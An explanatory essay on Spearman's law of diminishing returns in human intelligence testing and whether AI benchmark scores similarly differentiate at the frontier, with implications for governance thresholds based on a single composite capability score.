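# Whether AI Capabilities Differentiate at the Frontier, and Whether Governance Thresholds Should Rest on a Single Score

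## What a general factor is, and what it would mean for it to weaken

AI researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in a field such as mathematics, programming or biology. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others too. The British psychologist Charles Spearman described the same pattern in people in 1904, and psychologists summarize it with a statistic called the general factor, or g. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman reported that the pattern looked weaker among abler people, whose scores on different tests were less closely correlated. Psychologists call this weakening "differentiation" or "Spearman's law of diminishing returns."

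Whether AI models also differentiate now matters in practice, because some rules and proposals use a single number to determine when a model needs scrutiny or limits. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt "common limits" and hold at each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. The limits would be based on pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts held-out text after the first stage of training; lower is better) and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on behalf of Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

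A threshold on a single score works only if a model below it is also below the level of concern in every area that matters. This is the case when skill in each area, such as biology, closely tracks overall capability. If the correlation is weak, a model can score below the threshold and still be dangerous in biology. The worst case for the threshold is a correlation that weakens mainly among the strongest models, because those are the models it is meant to identify.

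The single number is often a composite score, which combines many benchmarks into an overall level of capability. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes one called the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) and likens it to an IQ test. The alternative is a domain-specific threshold, a level of ability in one risk area that triggers a duty or safeguard whatever the model's overall score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes company safety frameworks that work this way. Developers name certain capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

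### Correlation, loadings and the first component

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Suppose a hundred people take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test. If each person's arithmetic score follows from their vocabulary score along a rising straight line, the correlation is 1. If the vocabulary score is no help in guessing the arithmetic score, it is 0. A negative correlation means that people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. In between, a correlation of .5 means that someone one standard deviation above average in vocabulary will, on average, be half a standard deviation above average in arithmetic. (The standard deviation is the usual yardstick of spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.)

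A correlation between two tests is calculated across a group, so one person's two scores don't have one. The same two tests can correlate strongly in one group and weakly in another.

The positive manifold is the finding that scores on different tests or benchmarks are all positively correlated. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of an adult intelligence test, counts it among the most replicated findings in psychology. It was not inevitable, since time spent on Latin is time not spent on algebra, and such trade-offs could make some correlations negative. AI benchmarks also show a positive manifold. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared eight benchmarks and found that all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, ranging from .42 to .96.

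To reduce a table of correlations to one dimension, we first rescale every test to have an average of 0 and a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1. Twelve tests then have a total variance of 12. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most across people, with the squared weights adding up to 1 so that larger weights can't inflate the variance. The first-component share is this sum's variance divided by the total variance.

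A test's loading is its correlation with this component, or more broadly how strongly the test is related to the general factor. The square of the loading is the fraction of that test's variance that the component accounts for. The average of these squares over all the tests is the first-component share again, so researchers use that share to measure g saturation, the proportion of differences in scores that the general factor accounts for. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's intelligence test scores.

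A textbook chapter, *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, gives an example with six imaginary tests whose loadings on one common factor are .9, .8, .7, .6, .5 and .4. If that factor is all the tests share, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, which ranges from .72 for the strongest pair to .20 for the weakest. When principal component analysis is applied to these correlations alone, the first component carries 52% of the variance, with loadings from .88 down to .50. Factor analysis, a related method that fits only what the tests have in common, recovers the original loadings and gives 45%. The first component's share therefore slightly overstates g saturation, because it includes some variance that belongs to single tests.

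### A formula, and Spearman's twelve tests

There is a shortcut when every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r. With K tests, no test deserves more weight than another, so the first component is just an evenly weighted sum. Adding up K scores gives a variance of K (one unit from each test) plus K(K − 1)r (from the overlap between every pair, counted in both directions). Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 divides this by K, leaving 1 + (K − 1)r. The total variance is K, so:

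first-component share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Real correlations are never all equal, but applying the formula to their average gives a lower bound that is usually close to the exact value. The six imaginary tests have a mean correlation of .417, so the formula gives 51%, while the exact value is 52%.

The share also depends on the number of tests. Twelve unrelated tests still produce a share of 8%, because the first of twelve components always explains at least one-twelfth of the variance. A mean correlation of .466 produces a share of 57% with five tests but 51% with twelve. Comparing shares from batteries of different lengths can therefore be misleading, and AI studies often use only four or five benchmarks.

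Spearman's evidence for differentiation came from two groups of children who took the same twelve tests, which ranged from spotting absurdities and remembering sentences to tapping and strength of grip. *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009) reports that one group had 78 ordinary children and the other had 22 whom Spearman labeled "defective". In the table below, the two mean correlations are Spearman's, and the other rows were calculated from the formula.

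| | Ordinary children | Low-scoring children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean correlation among the 12 tests | .466 | .782 |
| First-component share | 51% | 80% |
| Typical loading | .71 | .89 |
| Variance left over in a typical test | 49% | 20% |

Even grip strength joins in. It correlated .46 with a test called Opposites among the ordinary children, and .72 among the low-scoring ones.

The exact values warrant some caution. Spearman corrected both sets of correlations for attenuation, which means he estimated what error-free tests would have shown. This correction raises the correlations above their raw values. Among the low-scoring children, it puts five of the correlations for the absurdities test at 1.00. With 22 children, those look like rough estimates.

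Still, the figures matter for a rule that relies on a single threshold. If scores follow a bell curve, a child whose overall score is exactly average for the group has about a 1 in 100 chance of scoring at least one standard deviation above average on a particular test when the first component explains 80% of the variance, and about an 8 in 100 chance when it explains 51%. Similarly, an overall score would miss an AI model that is average overall but well above average in one risk area.

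However, each of those chances uses the group's own standard deviation as its unit, and a correlation can fall for two different reasons. Each score can be treated as the sum of a part common to all the tests and a part specific to one test. Correlations fall if the specific parts grow, which is what people usually mean by specialization. They also fall if the group becomes more alike in the common part, an effect called range restriction, which occurs when we look only at people or models of similar ability. If the spread of general ability in the low-scoring group were halved and the test-specific parts stayed the same, the mean correlation would fall from .782 to about .47, almost exactly the figure for ordinary children, even though nobody had become more specialized.

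For a regulator, range restriction is the less worrying of the two reasons. A model can slip under a threshold because of residual spread, meaning how widely scores in one domain vary among models with the same overall score. Range restriction by itself doesn't change that spread, at least when it is measured in fixed units. A lower correlation among the top models is therefore only a first hint of trouble, and a regulator has to look at the residual spread as well.

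### Differentiation, uneven profiles and new dimensions

People often run differentiation together with two other claims, and evidence for one of them can pass for evidence for another.

Differentiation is a claim about how a whole population changes as ability rises. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021) describes it as scores being more g-saturated and more strongly correlated among people with low g than among people with high g. Showing it in AI requires testing many models, over a wide range of ability, on the same benchmarks. The correlations or loadings must be lower among the stronger models, by more than range restriction would produce, and on benchmarks that are still hard enough to tell strong models apart. A benchmark on which all the top models score 97% has reached its ceiling,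 and their scores on it can hardly correlate with anything. Research on humans gives reason not to expect a clear answer, since *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* describes the results as discordant and the effect as not strong.

An uneven profile is a property of a single model that is strong in some areas and weak in others. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that scores 155 overall but does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model scoring 160. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point difference corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the research group METR. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own domain.

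One model is enough to establish an uneven profile, as long as its domain scores are on a common scale and the gap between them is larger than measurement error. But some profiles will be uneven at every level of ability whenever the correlations between domains are below 1. Spearman argued that, across the huge number of things a person might do, everyone, whatever their ability, is "a genius at something, as well as an idiot at something." Uneven profiles are evidence of differentiation only if they become more uneven as overall ability rises, and showing that again requires many models.

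Another claim is that new benchmarks reveal further dimensions. Under this claim, the battery changes but the models need not. If a school adds swimming to its exams in algebra, Latin and history, the first component's share will probably drop even though the pupils are the same. One can test the claim by keeping the set of models fixed, adding the benchmark, and checking whether a second component grows by more than chance would allow.

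Krakauer reports something similar in AI. Four older benchmarks, covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics and short programming tasks, behaved almost like a single test. When the analysis also included GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, signs of a second dimension appeared as models built to reason at length arrived. The evidence is thin, because only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks, and the first component still explained 90% of the variance across them. The kind of model also changed, not just the set of benchmarks.

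These claims call for different changes to a threshold rule. If models differentiate, a composite score becomes a poorer guide as the threshold rises. Uneven profiles can be a problem at any threshold, and the obvious response is to test each model directly in the risky domains. A missing dimension is a different problem, because a composite score cannot reflect an ability that none of its benchmarks measure, however strongly those benchmarks correlate.

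### A summary of correlations or a cause of them

The arithmetic so far does not require that general intelligence exist inside anyone. The textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* distinguishes components from factors. A component is a weighted sum of the test scores, and so a consequence of them, whereas a factor model treats the factor as their cause. Choosing a factor model does not show that the cause exists. According to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, most researchers agree that a general factor can describe the positive manifold, but they still argue about what the factor means.

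Spearman favored a causal explanation, in which g is a mental energy that drives many separate engines, one for each kind of task. Differentiation then follows from diminishing returns. A ship making 15 knots on a moderate amount of coal can gain another five by burning more, but doubling the extra coal won't add ten. Likewise, a person with plenty of energy gains little from more of it, so differences between such people depend mainly on their engines. In Tucker-Drob's version, a shortage of general resources limits people of low ability in every domain, while the limits on people of high ability are specific to each domain. Spearman said only that differentiation might be a genuine law, noting that the abler groups, such as university students, had mostly been through some selection, which would lower their correlations anyway.

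Sampling theory, the main rival account, explains correlated test scores without a general cause. According to the theory, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains it, any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and that overlap is enough to make their scores correlate. The same could apply to AI. A biology benchmark and a law benchmark both reward a model for reading long questions carefully, so their scores would rise together even if knowledge of biology and knowledge of law were unrelated.

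Both accounts can explain the same table of correlations, and a first-component share of 80% does not favor either. But they have different implications for setting limits. If one underlying capacity drives every ability, limiting that capacity limits them all. If the correlations come from overlap, a developer could train the parts that do not overlap, and a model could get much better at biology while its composite score barely moved.

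AI models' abilities may correlate for reasons that psychologists do not have to worry about in the same form. Krakauer points out that models learn from much the same internet text, and that later models tend to be better at everything than earlier ones. Either could produce a strong general factor without any shared mechanism. Such a factor would depend on how developers currently build models, and they could weaken it by building the next ones differently.

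## Comparing people of high and low ability

The oldest way to test for differentiation is to divide people into high- and low-ability groups and compare how closely other tests correlate in each. Ian Deary and colleagues did this in *Intelligence and the differentiation hypothesis* (1996) with 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, who took eight aptitude tests, including verbal reasoning, numerical ability, mechanical reasoning and spelling. Sorjonen and colleagues report the main figures.

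Deary and colleagues used the verbal reasoning test only to sort the children into high and low scorers. Within each group they correlated the other seven tests and calculated the first-component share, which was 43.6% among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. Some researchers compare mean correlations instead, which is nearly equivalent. The Irish shares correspond to mean correlations of about .34 and .26 under the formula (1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

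The correlations have to exclude the sorting test because the split distorts it more than any other test. Children in the high group all did fairly well on verbal reasoning, the sorting test here, so their scores on it vary less than before the split, which lowers its correlations with the other tests. Luck adds to the distortion, because a child who guesses well on the sorting test may land in the high group without being abler, and the lucky guesses raise only that score.

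A person's total score measures general ability more accurately than any single test, but sorting people by total score creates artificial negative correlations between the tests. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, decided against it for this reason. If everyone in a group has the same total, anyone who does well on one test must have done worse on the others. For K standardized tests with mean correlation r, the variance of the total is K + K(K − 1)r. In this group that variance is zero, so r must be −1/(K − 1), which is −.33 for four tests, regardless of who is in the group. Real groups contain a range of totals, which weakens the effect, but sorting by total still lowers the correlations, and lowers them more in groups with a narrower range.

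As a compromise, Arden and Plomin sorted people by the test with the highest loading and analyzed the remaining tests. But even a good test puts some people in the wrong group, so the two groups differ less in general ability than on the sorting test, and any real differentiation between them looks smaller than it is.

### How a narrower group lowers a correlation

Suppose a single general factor accounts for everything that a set of tests has in common, and each test has a squared loading of .8. A person's score is then

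score = √.8 × g + u

where g has a variance of 1 and u, the part unique to that test, has a variance of .2. The total variance is .8 + .2 = 1. Two such tests share only the g part, so their covariance is .8 and their correlation is .8 / 1 = .80.

Now pick a group in which g varies only a quarter as much, which means that its standard deviation is half as large. The g part of each score now has a variance of .8 × .25 = .2. The unique part still has a variance of .2, so the total is .4, and the correlation is .2 / .4 = .50. In general, if a is the squared loading in the full population and k is the fraction of the variance in g that remains, the correlation within the group is

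ka / (ka + 1 − a)

An extra unit of g still adds √.8, or about .89, to every score, so the unstandardized loadings have not changed. The unique part of each score also varies as much as before. But a researcher who standardizes the scores within the narrow group will find that each test correlates .71 with g instead of .89, and might easily mistake this for differentiation.

A careless split can produce such a result even when no real difference exists. Suppose that in some population all the tests correlate .80, scores follow a bell curve, and nobody is more specialized than anybody else. If a researcher splits off the top tenth on one test, that group's scores on the test have a standard deviation of .41, against .84 for everyone else. Because the top group's range is narrower, the remaining tests correlate .57 in that group and .75 in the other nine-tenths. If there are seven remaining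 tests, the first component accounts for 63% of the variance in the top group and 79% in the rest. This gap is twice the one Deary and colleagues found in the Irish data, and it comes entirely from where the researcher made the cut. Splitting off the bottom tenth instead would reverse the figures and appear to refute Spearman.

Cutting at the median avoids the false gap as long as the scores are symmetrical. Both halves then have the same spread, and the remaining tests correlate .66 in each. With skewed scores, one half has a wider spread and the false gap returns. Arden and Plomin tried various cut-off points, looking for groups with similar standard deviations, but skew still distorted the results, so they converted each child's score to a rank, and the ranks to a bell curve, before splitting the sample.

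A small difference in spread could produce the whole gap between .34 and .26 in the Irish data when verbal reasoning is the sorting test. The high scorers' standard deviation in g would need to be only 19% smaller than the low scorers'. A median split on a symmetrical test should not produce a difference that large, but a split on a skewed test could. Somewhat reassuringly, *The g Factor*, menghu's blog post on the psychologist Arthur Jensen's book of that name, reports that g accounts for less of the variance in the upper half of the IQ distribution than in the lower half, even though the two halves have equal variance.

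Spearman's second line of evidence shows how hard it is to separate range restriction from differentiation after the fact. He compared how strongly similar tests correlated with g among schoolchildren in grades 4 to 8 and among university students. The correlations were .84 in the children and .71 in the students for analogies, .88 and .53 for sentence completion, .86 and .45 for following directions, and .41 and .22 for remembering digits.

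University selection had narrowed the students' range of ability. The children's range was unusually wide because they came from five school grades, which cover about five years of growth, and older children tend to do better on everything. (AI models released in different years raise the same problem.) If range restriction were the whole explanation, the formula above should give roughly the same k for every test, but it gives .42 for analogies, .25 for digits, .11 for completion and .09 for directions. Range restriction alone therefore doesn't fit well, though differences between the two samples and their tests could easily account for the mismatch.

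### Very low scorers

A study by Detterman and Daniel (1989) revived interest in the question. According to *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* (2026), they took the large samples used to set norms for the Wechsler intelligence tests for children and adults, divided them into five groups from low to high ability, and correlated the subtests within each group. The correlations were highest in the low groups. Arden and Plomin report that the common factor was up to twice as large in the low-ability group as in the high-ability group.

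Range restriction does not obviously explain this result. If the five groups are symmetrical slices of a bell curve, the lowest group covers as narrow a range as the highest, so their correlations should be equally low.

Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, objected instead that supporting studies had tended to compare people with IQs below 78 with people in higher ranges, using tests that distinguished poorly among able people. People in the high group reach the maximum score on such tests, which lowers the correlations in that group. They therefore used tests hard enough for able people. Arden and Plomin count their study among those that went against Spearman.

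The point about IQs below 78 may matter more than the one about easy tests. On the usual scale, only about 7% of people score that low. Some of them have conditions that impair every ability, and a group containing many such people will show high correlations between all abilities. Spearman's 22 low-scoring children came from this part of the range. Correlations may be unusually strong near the bottom and roughly constant everywhere else. That would confirm Spearman's observation about his two groups but give no reason to expect g to keep weakening among the most able.

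When g does weaken, the implications depend on what replaces it. *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* cites Colom and colleagues (2002), who found that group factors represent the variance better in abler populations. A group factor is what tests of one kind, such as verbal tests, have in common beyond g. If group factors grow, able people have real strengths in whole domains, but if only the unique part of each test grows, the extra variation may be little more than quirks of individual tests or measurement error.

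### Splits within the ordinary range

Dividing a broad sample in half relies less on the extremes. The Irish study did this, and so did Arden and Plomin with British twins born between 1994 and 1996. The twins took four tests at each of three ages, by telephone at 7, from booklets sent to their parents at 9, and over the internet at 10. The analysis covered 9,632 children at age 7, 6,169 at age 9 and 1,645 at age 10. Arden and Plomin split each pair of twins between two samples and ran every analysis on both. They left out scores more than three standard deviations from the mean and children with severe medical problems.

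The British figures in the table are averages of the two samples. The mean correlations are calculated from the shares with the same formula as before, so they are slightly too high.

| Children | Sorting test | Tests left | Share, low group | Share, high group | Mean correlation, low and high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irish | Verbal reasoning | 7 | 43.6% | 36.2% | .34 and .26 |
| Irish | Space relations | 7 | 52.9% | 46.2% | .45 and .37 |
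| Irish | Numerical ability | 7 | 46.2% | 40.9% | .37 and .31 |
| British, age 7 | Vocabulary | 3 | 45.8% | 41.7% | .19 and .12 |
| British, age 9 | Puzzles | 3 | 52.9% | 51.1% | .29 and .27 |
| British, age 10 | Vocabulary | 3 | 53.8% | 50.8% | .31 and .26 |

In every row, the difference is in the direction Spearman expected. The differences are larger than the small gaps in the British shares suggest, because even three unrelated tests would give a share of 33%. At age 7, the mean correlation is about a third lower in the high-ability group.

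Arden and Plomin nevertheless called the evidence "scant", because with boys and girls together the difference was statistically significant only at age 7. Their test compares the first component's share of the variance in the two groups. In one sample, that share was 8.5% larger in the low group at age 7, which was significant, and 7.8% larger at age 10, which was not. The effect hardly changed between those ages, but the groups shrank from about 2,400 children each to about 400. The age 9 results are better evidence against Spearman, because the groups had more than 1,500 children each and in one sample the shares differed by less than half a percentage point.

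With boys and girls considered separately, the three ages and two samples give twelve comparisons, and the low-ability group had the higher share in eleven. This is weaker evidence than twelve independent comparisons would be, because each child in one sample has a twin in the other and many children took part at more than one age. Still, such a regular pattern is hard to explain by chance alone.

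Sample size also weakens another negative result. Arden and Plomin report that Facon (2004) found no convincing evidence of differentiation among 574 French children aged 4 to 9. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, cite a calculation that a study needs at least 1,450 people for an 80% chance of detecting ability differentiation. The calculation is for a model that lets loadings vary continuously with ability, so it doesn't carry over exactly to other methods, but a study of 574 children could easily miss a modest effect.

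The same can't be said of the Danish study that Arden and Plomin also list on the negative side, which had two samples of more than 25,000 military draftees each. The results in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns in normative samples for the WISC-IV* (Saklofske, Yang and colleagues, 2008) are just as hard to dismiss. The researchers analyzed large norm samples for newer editions of the two Wechsler tests that Detterman and Daniel had used. The children's samples came from the United States, Canada and Australia, and the adult samples from those countries and the Netherlands. They found no evidence that g weakens with either ability or age. Since the tests belong to the same family, the choice of test battery can't easily explain why Detterman and Daniel found a large effect and Saklofske, Yang and colleagues found none. Differences in how researchers form groups and estimate g saturation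 more likely explain it.

### Groups that nobody had to create

Researchers can avoid the problem of splitting a distribution by comparing existing groups with different average scores. Te Nijenhuis and Hartmann (2006), in *Spearman's "Law of Diminishing Returns" in samples of Dutch and immigrant children and adults*, used five samples of Dutch people and immigrants to the Netherlands who had taken ordinary cognitive tests or tests of suitability for safety-related work. The groups' average scores differed by 1 to 1.5 standard deviations, which is similar to the gap in general ability that a median split creates. The variance and reliability of the scores were very similar across groups, so range restriction should have had little influence.

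The effects ranged from −0.012 to 0.097 and averaged 0.02. If these are differences in the proportion of variance that g accounts for, the average is two percentage points, compared with five to seven in the Irish schools. Te Nijenhuis and Hartmann called the effects modest but considered them consistent with more than 75 years of research establishing that Spearman's law is real. That seems generous, since an average of 0.02, with at least one sample going the other way, is also about what one would expect without differentiation.

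A weakness of this design is that the groups differ in more than their scores. Some immigrants, for example, take the tests in a language they are still learning. Sorjonen and Melin (2020) showed by simulation in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* that this kind of disturbance can create the appearance of differentiation. Low motivation and illness can do the same. A fever lowers all of a child's scores that day, so the child is likely to end up in the low group and raise the correlations there.

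Tests correlated .26 on average among the high-scoring Irish pupils and .34 among the low-scoring pupils. A small number of children who were ill or had given up would be enough to account for the whole gap. If 3 or 4 in every 100 people lost two standard deviations on both of two tests for these reasons, a correlation of .26 would rise to .34. Nothing in the Irish figures shows that this happened.

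In the Dutch samples, language difficulties would probably have exaggerated the effect. The true effect there may be even smaller than 0.02.

### A century of studies

Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years. They found that both the mean correlation between tests and the tests' loadings on g fall as ability rises, and that this effect stayed nearly constant over that period. Hartmann and Nyborg, in a large review cited by Arden and Plomin, had also concluded that the balance of evidence favored a stronger g among less able people. Bardach and colleagues describe the support for ability differentiation as relatively consistent.

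Chance can't plausibly explain the average result of that many studies. But a meta-analysis can't remove a flaw that many of its studies share. If researchers repeatedly give able people tests that are too easy, or compare groups with unequal spread, those errors carry into the average. A steady effect over a hundred years could therefore come from a real feature of human ability or from an uncorrected mistake. Journals may also prefer positive findings, although they did publish the negative results from France, Denmark and the Wechsler samples.

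Studies disagree on whether g weakens as children grow up. Spearman thought it might, and cited data from the psychologist Cyril Burt in which a reasoning test correlated .78 with teachers' estimates at ages 10–11 but only .59 at ages 13–14. Blum and Holling found that correlations and loadings rose with age. The first-component share also rose among the British twins, from 48% at age 7 to 54% at age 10, although the tests changed as well. Hartmann and Nyborg found no weakening with age once they held ability constant. A study that mixes ages can therefore confuse the effect of age with that of ability, particularly if the older children also score higher.

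The practical effect in the ordinary range is small. Among Irish pupils whose overall score is exactly average for their group, about 9 in 100 of the low scorers and between 10 and 11 in 100 of the high scorers would score at least one standard deviation above the group average on a particular test. These estimates use the first-component shares from the verbal reasoning split and assume that scores follow bell curves. The same calculation for Spearman's two groups gave 1 in 100 for the low group and 8 in 100 for the high group. In the Irish sample, an overall score was a rough guide to any single ability in the lower half and only slightly rougher in the upper half.

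Whether the same holds for exceptionally able people is a separate question. *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* reports that Jensen believed g breaks down altogether around four standard deviations from the mean, and it recommends reporting verbal and perceptual scores separately for people with very high IQs. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 30,000 is that far above average. A representative sample the size of the Irish one would probably include no such person, and the two Danish samples together would include only one or two. Splitting a sample in half can't settle the question either, because it gives only one difference between two averages. That difference could come from a steady decline in g across the whole range, unusually strong correlations near the bottom, or a sharp drop near the top.

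## Models in which the strength of g changes with ability

Around 2010, researchers began analyzing the whole sample together instead of splitting it, and letting the link between g and each test change gradually with ability.

In an ordinary factor model, the expected score on a test rises with g along a straight line. The nonlinear factor model adds a squared term, which lets the line bend:

score = a + b·g + c·g² + error

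Here g has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a is the expected score of someone with average g. The error is everything in the score that is unrelated to g, so it includes narrow abilities as well as luck. Each extra unit of g raises the expected score by the slope of the curve, which is

slope = b + 2c·g

The slope serves as the loading, but it can vary with the person's ability. If c is 0, the line is straight and the loading is the same for everyone. Differentiation corresponds to a negative c, which makes the curve flatten as g rises.

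Suppose b is .7, c is −.05 and the error variance is .51. The share of variance that g accounts for at a given point is the squared slope divided by the sum of the squared slope and the error variance.

| g | Slope | g's share of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | .9 | 61% |
| −1 | .8 | 56% |
| 0 | .7 | 49% |
| +1 | .6 | 41% |
| +2 | .5 | 33% |

Each row gives the share that g would have in a whole population with that slope, so g varies equally in every row and range restriction doesn't affect the shares. Although the share nearly halves, the bend is slight. At g = +2 the expected score is .2 standard deviations lower than a straight line would give, so detecting the bend takes a large sample.

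The error variance in this example is the same in every row, so people at g = +2 miss their expected score by as much as people at g = −2, typically by about .7 of a standard deviation. The share falls only because extra g adds less to the score. For a rule based on an overall score, this is a fairly mild kind of differentiation, since the error in predicting each domain from that score, measured in fixed units, stays the same as ability rises.

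Testing whether abler people are also more uneven requires a model in which the error variance can change too. Dylan Molenaar and colleagues proposed one in *Modeling differentiation of cognitive abilities within the higher-order factor model* (2010). In moderated factor analysis, the researcher chooses a moderator, such as age or g itself. Each loading is a starting value plus a coefficient times the moderator, and each error variance can have its own coefficient. The researcher then fits the model with and without these coefficients and checks whether they improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

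Molenaar and colleagues distinguished five ways in which differentiation can arise when g affects test scores through group factors. For example, g's effect on verbal ability might weaken while verbal ability's effect on vocabulary scores stays the same. In a real data set, they found weak evidence that g weakens with ability and no evidence that it weakens with age. They concluded that the traditional method can mislead.

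Unlike both of these models, local structural equation models don't assume a shape for the change. *Exploring factor model parameters across continuous variables with local structural equation models* (Hildebrandt, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2016) compares them with other approaches. The researcher picks a point on the moderator, say 12 years of education, gives people near that point a lot of weight and people far from it very little, and fits an ordinary factor model to the weighted sample. Repeating this at 13 years, 14 years and so on shows how the loadings change, including any sudden shift that a parabola would smooth over.

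The drawback is that weighting people by a test score narrows the range of ability at every point, which reintroduces range restriction. Hartung, Doebler and colleagues (2018), in *Dedifferentiation and differentiation of intelligence in adults*, tested whether age and years of education moderated the relation between fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge), and found no significant effect of either. Education is only a loose proxy for ability, so this is weak evidence against differentiation.

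### Results from large test batteries

The best-documented application of the nonlinear model is Tucker-Drob's. It uses data from 6,273 people aged 4 to 101, chosen to represent the US population. They took the Woodcock–Johnson III, a battery of cognitive tests. Two tests measured each of seven abilities: knowledge, visual–spatial thinking, reasoning, processing speed, short-term memory, long-term retrieval and auditory processing. Tucker-Drob analyzed schoolchildren, college students and other adults separately and allowed for the effect of age on each ability.

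The seven abilities and three groups gave 21 estimates of c. All were negative, and 11 were statistically significant at the .01 level. Tucker-Drob estimates that g's share drops by roughly 20 to 45 percentage points between the 7th and 93rd percentiles of g. The shares below are averages over the seven abilities, calculated from the published estimates for a person of average age in each group.

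| Group | People | Share at the 7th percentile | Share at the 93rd percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schoolchildren | 4,057 | 52% | 33% |
| College students | 779 | 54% | 16% |
| Other adults | 1,437 | 77% | 32% |

These drops look much larger than the five to seven points in the Irish schools, partly because they span a wider range of ability. The averages of the two halves in a median split are only about 1.6 standard deviations apart, while the 7th and 93rd percentiles are almost 3 apart.

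Another part may come from the parabola. Among the adults, the estimated slope for knowledge is 24.2 − 14.2g, which reaches zero at g = 1.7. About 1 adult in 23 would be above that point, where the model implies that people with more g know less. This implausible result arises because a parabola has to turn over somewhere, and Tucker-Drob warns against extending one beyond the range of the data. The model may describe the middle of the distribution well and still be useless for the top few percent.

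In *Interpreting the g Loadings of Intelligence Test Composite Scores*, Reynolds (2013) fitted the same kind of model to the Differential Ability Scales, a battery for children, using the norm sample in four age groups from 5 to 17. The nonlinear models fitted better than the linear ones, and the loadings of verbal ability, visual–spatial ability, working memory and processing speed fell as g rose. The bend for nonverbal reasoning wasn't statistically significant, whereas in Tucker-Drob's data the bend for reasoning was significant in all three groups.

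Bardach and colleagues analyzed an even larger dataset of 17,979 American children, tested up to seven times between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade. Of 34 estimates of the bend, 26 were significantly negative, six were close to zero and two were positive. Most were small, between about −.04 and −.16. For reading, the bend disappeared from third grade on.

*Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review by Moritz Breit and colleagues, included only methodologically sound studies, 51 in total, with 264,300 participants. The results mostly supported the idea that g is weaker at higher ability, in both children and adults, with effects large enough to matter in practice. They didn't support the idea that g weakens as children grow up.

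*General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* pools estimates of c from 29 samples, collected in norming 20 German tests, with 42,207 children and adolescents. The average c is −.046, with a 95% confidence interval from −.064 to −.028, and the effect of age is practically zero. If b is .7 and the error variance is .51, as in the example above, a c of −.046 means that g's share falls from 61% at g = −2 to 34% at g = +2. With a c of −.028 it falls from 56% to 40%, and with a c of −.064 from 64% to 28%.

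Breit and colleagues also examined the effect at different ages in *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025). They used the German norm samples for the Wechsler tests, 4,129 people aged from two to nearly ninety. According to *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026), g was weaker among abler people at every age. The effect was fairly stable in childhood, grew sharply between mid-adolescence and the late twenties, and then moderated. Breit and colleagues recommend that psychologists report an IQ with a margin of error that depends on the person's age and ability.

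### How an easy test produces the same curve

All of this assumes that a point on a test represents the same amount of ability at the top of the scale as in the middle, which isn't true of many tests.

Psychologists often model the chance of answering a question correctly, p, as an S-shaped logistic curve that rises with ability. The slope of that curve is p(1 − p). For someone who gets half the questions right, the slope is .5 × .5 = .25, and for someone who gets 95% right, it is .95 × .05, or about .05. A gain in ability that would raise the first person's score from 50% to 55% would raise the second's from 95% to only about 96%.

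Now imagine that ability on every test rises with g along a perfectly straight line and nobody is specialized. If the test is easy, most people are on the upper part of the S, where it flattens. A researcher who fits the nonlinear model to the percentages will find a negative c and may announce differentiation. If the test is too hard, most people are on the lower part, where the curve steepens, and c comes out positive. (AI benchmarks usually report the percentage of correct answers, so the same trap awaits anyone who looks for differentiation in them.)

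Molenaar (2018), in *On the Problem of Spurious Non-Linear Effects in Aggregated Scores*, simulated data with no real effect. Raw totals gave a false positive 3–9% of the time when the scales were evenly spaced and 88–94% of the time when they were unevenly spaced.

Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013) raised a similar objection to the older split-sample studies in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*. They simulated tests with skewed scores. Positive skew, where most people score low and a few score high, produced the pattern Spearman described, and negative skew produced its reverse. Even skew small enough for most researchers to consider harmless could have this effect. They broadly reproduced the result in real data on twins reared apart. Since most of the evidence for differentiation comes from split samples, they questioned whether that evidence supports Spearman at all.

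Nonlinear models did better in those simulations, where Murray and colleagues found no curved loadings. But Sorjonen and Melin report that the same study did find curved loadings in batteries with negative skew, which easy tests tend to have. False signs of differentiation can therefore appear in a split sample if the battery is hard, and in a nonlinear model if it is easy.

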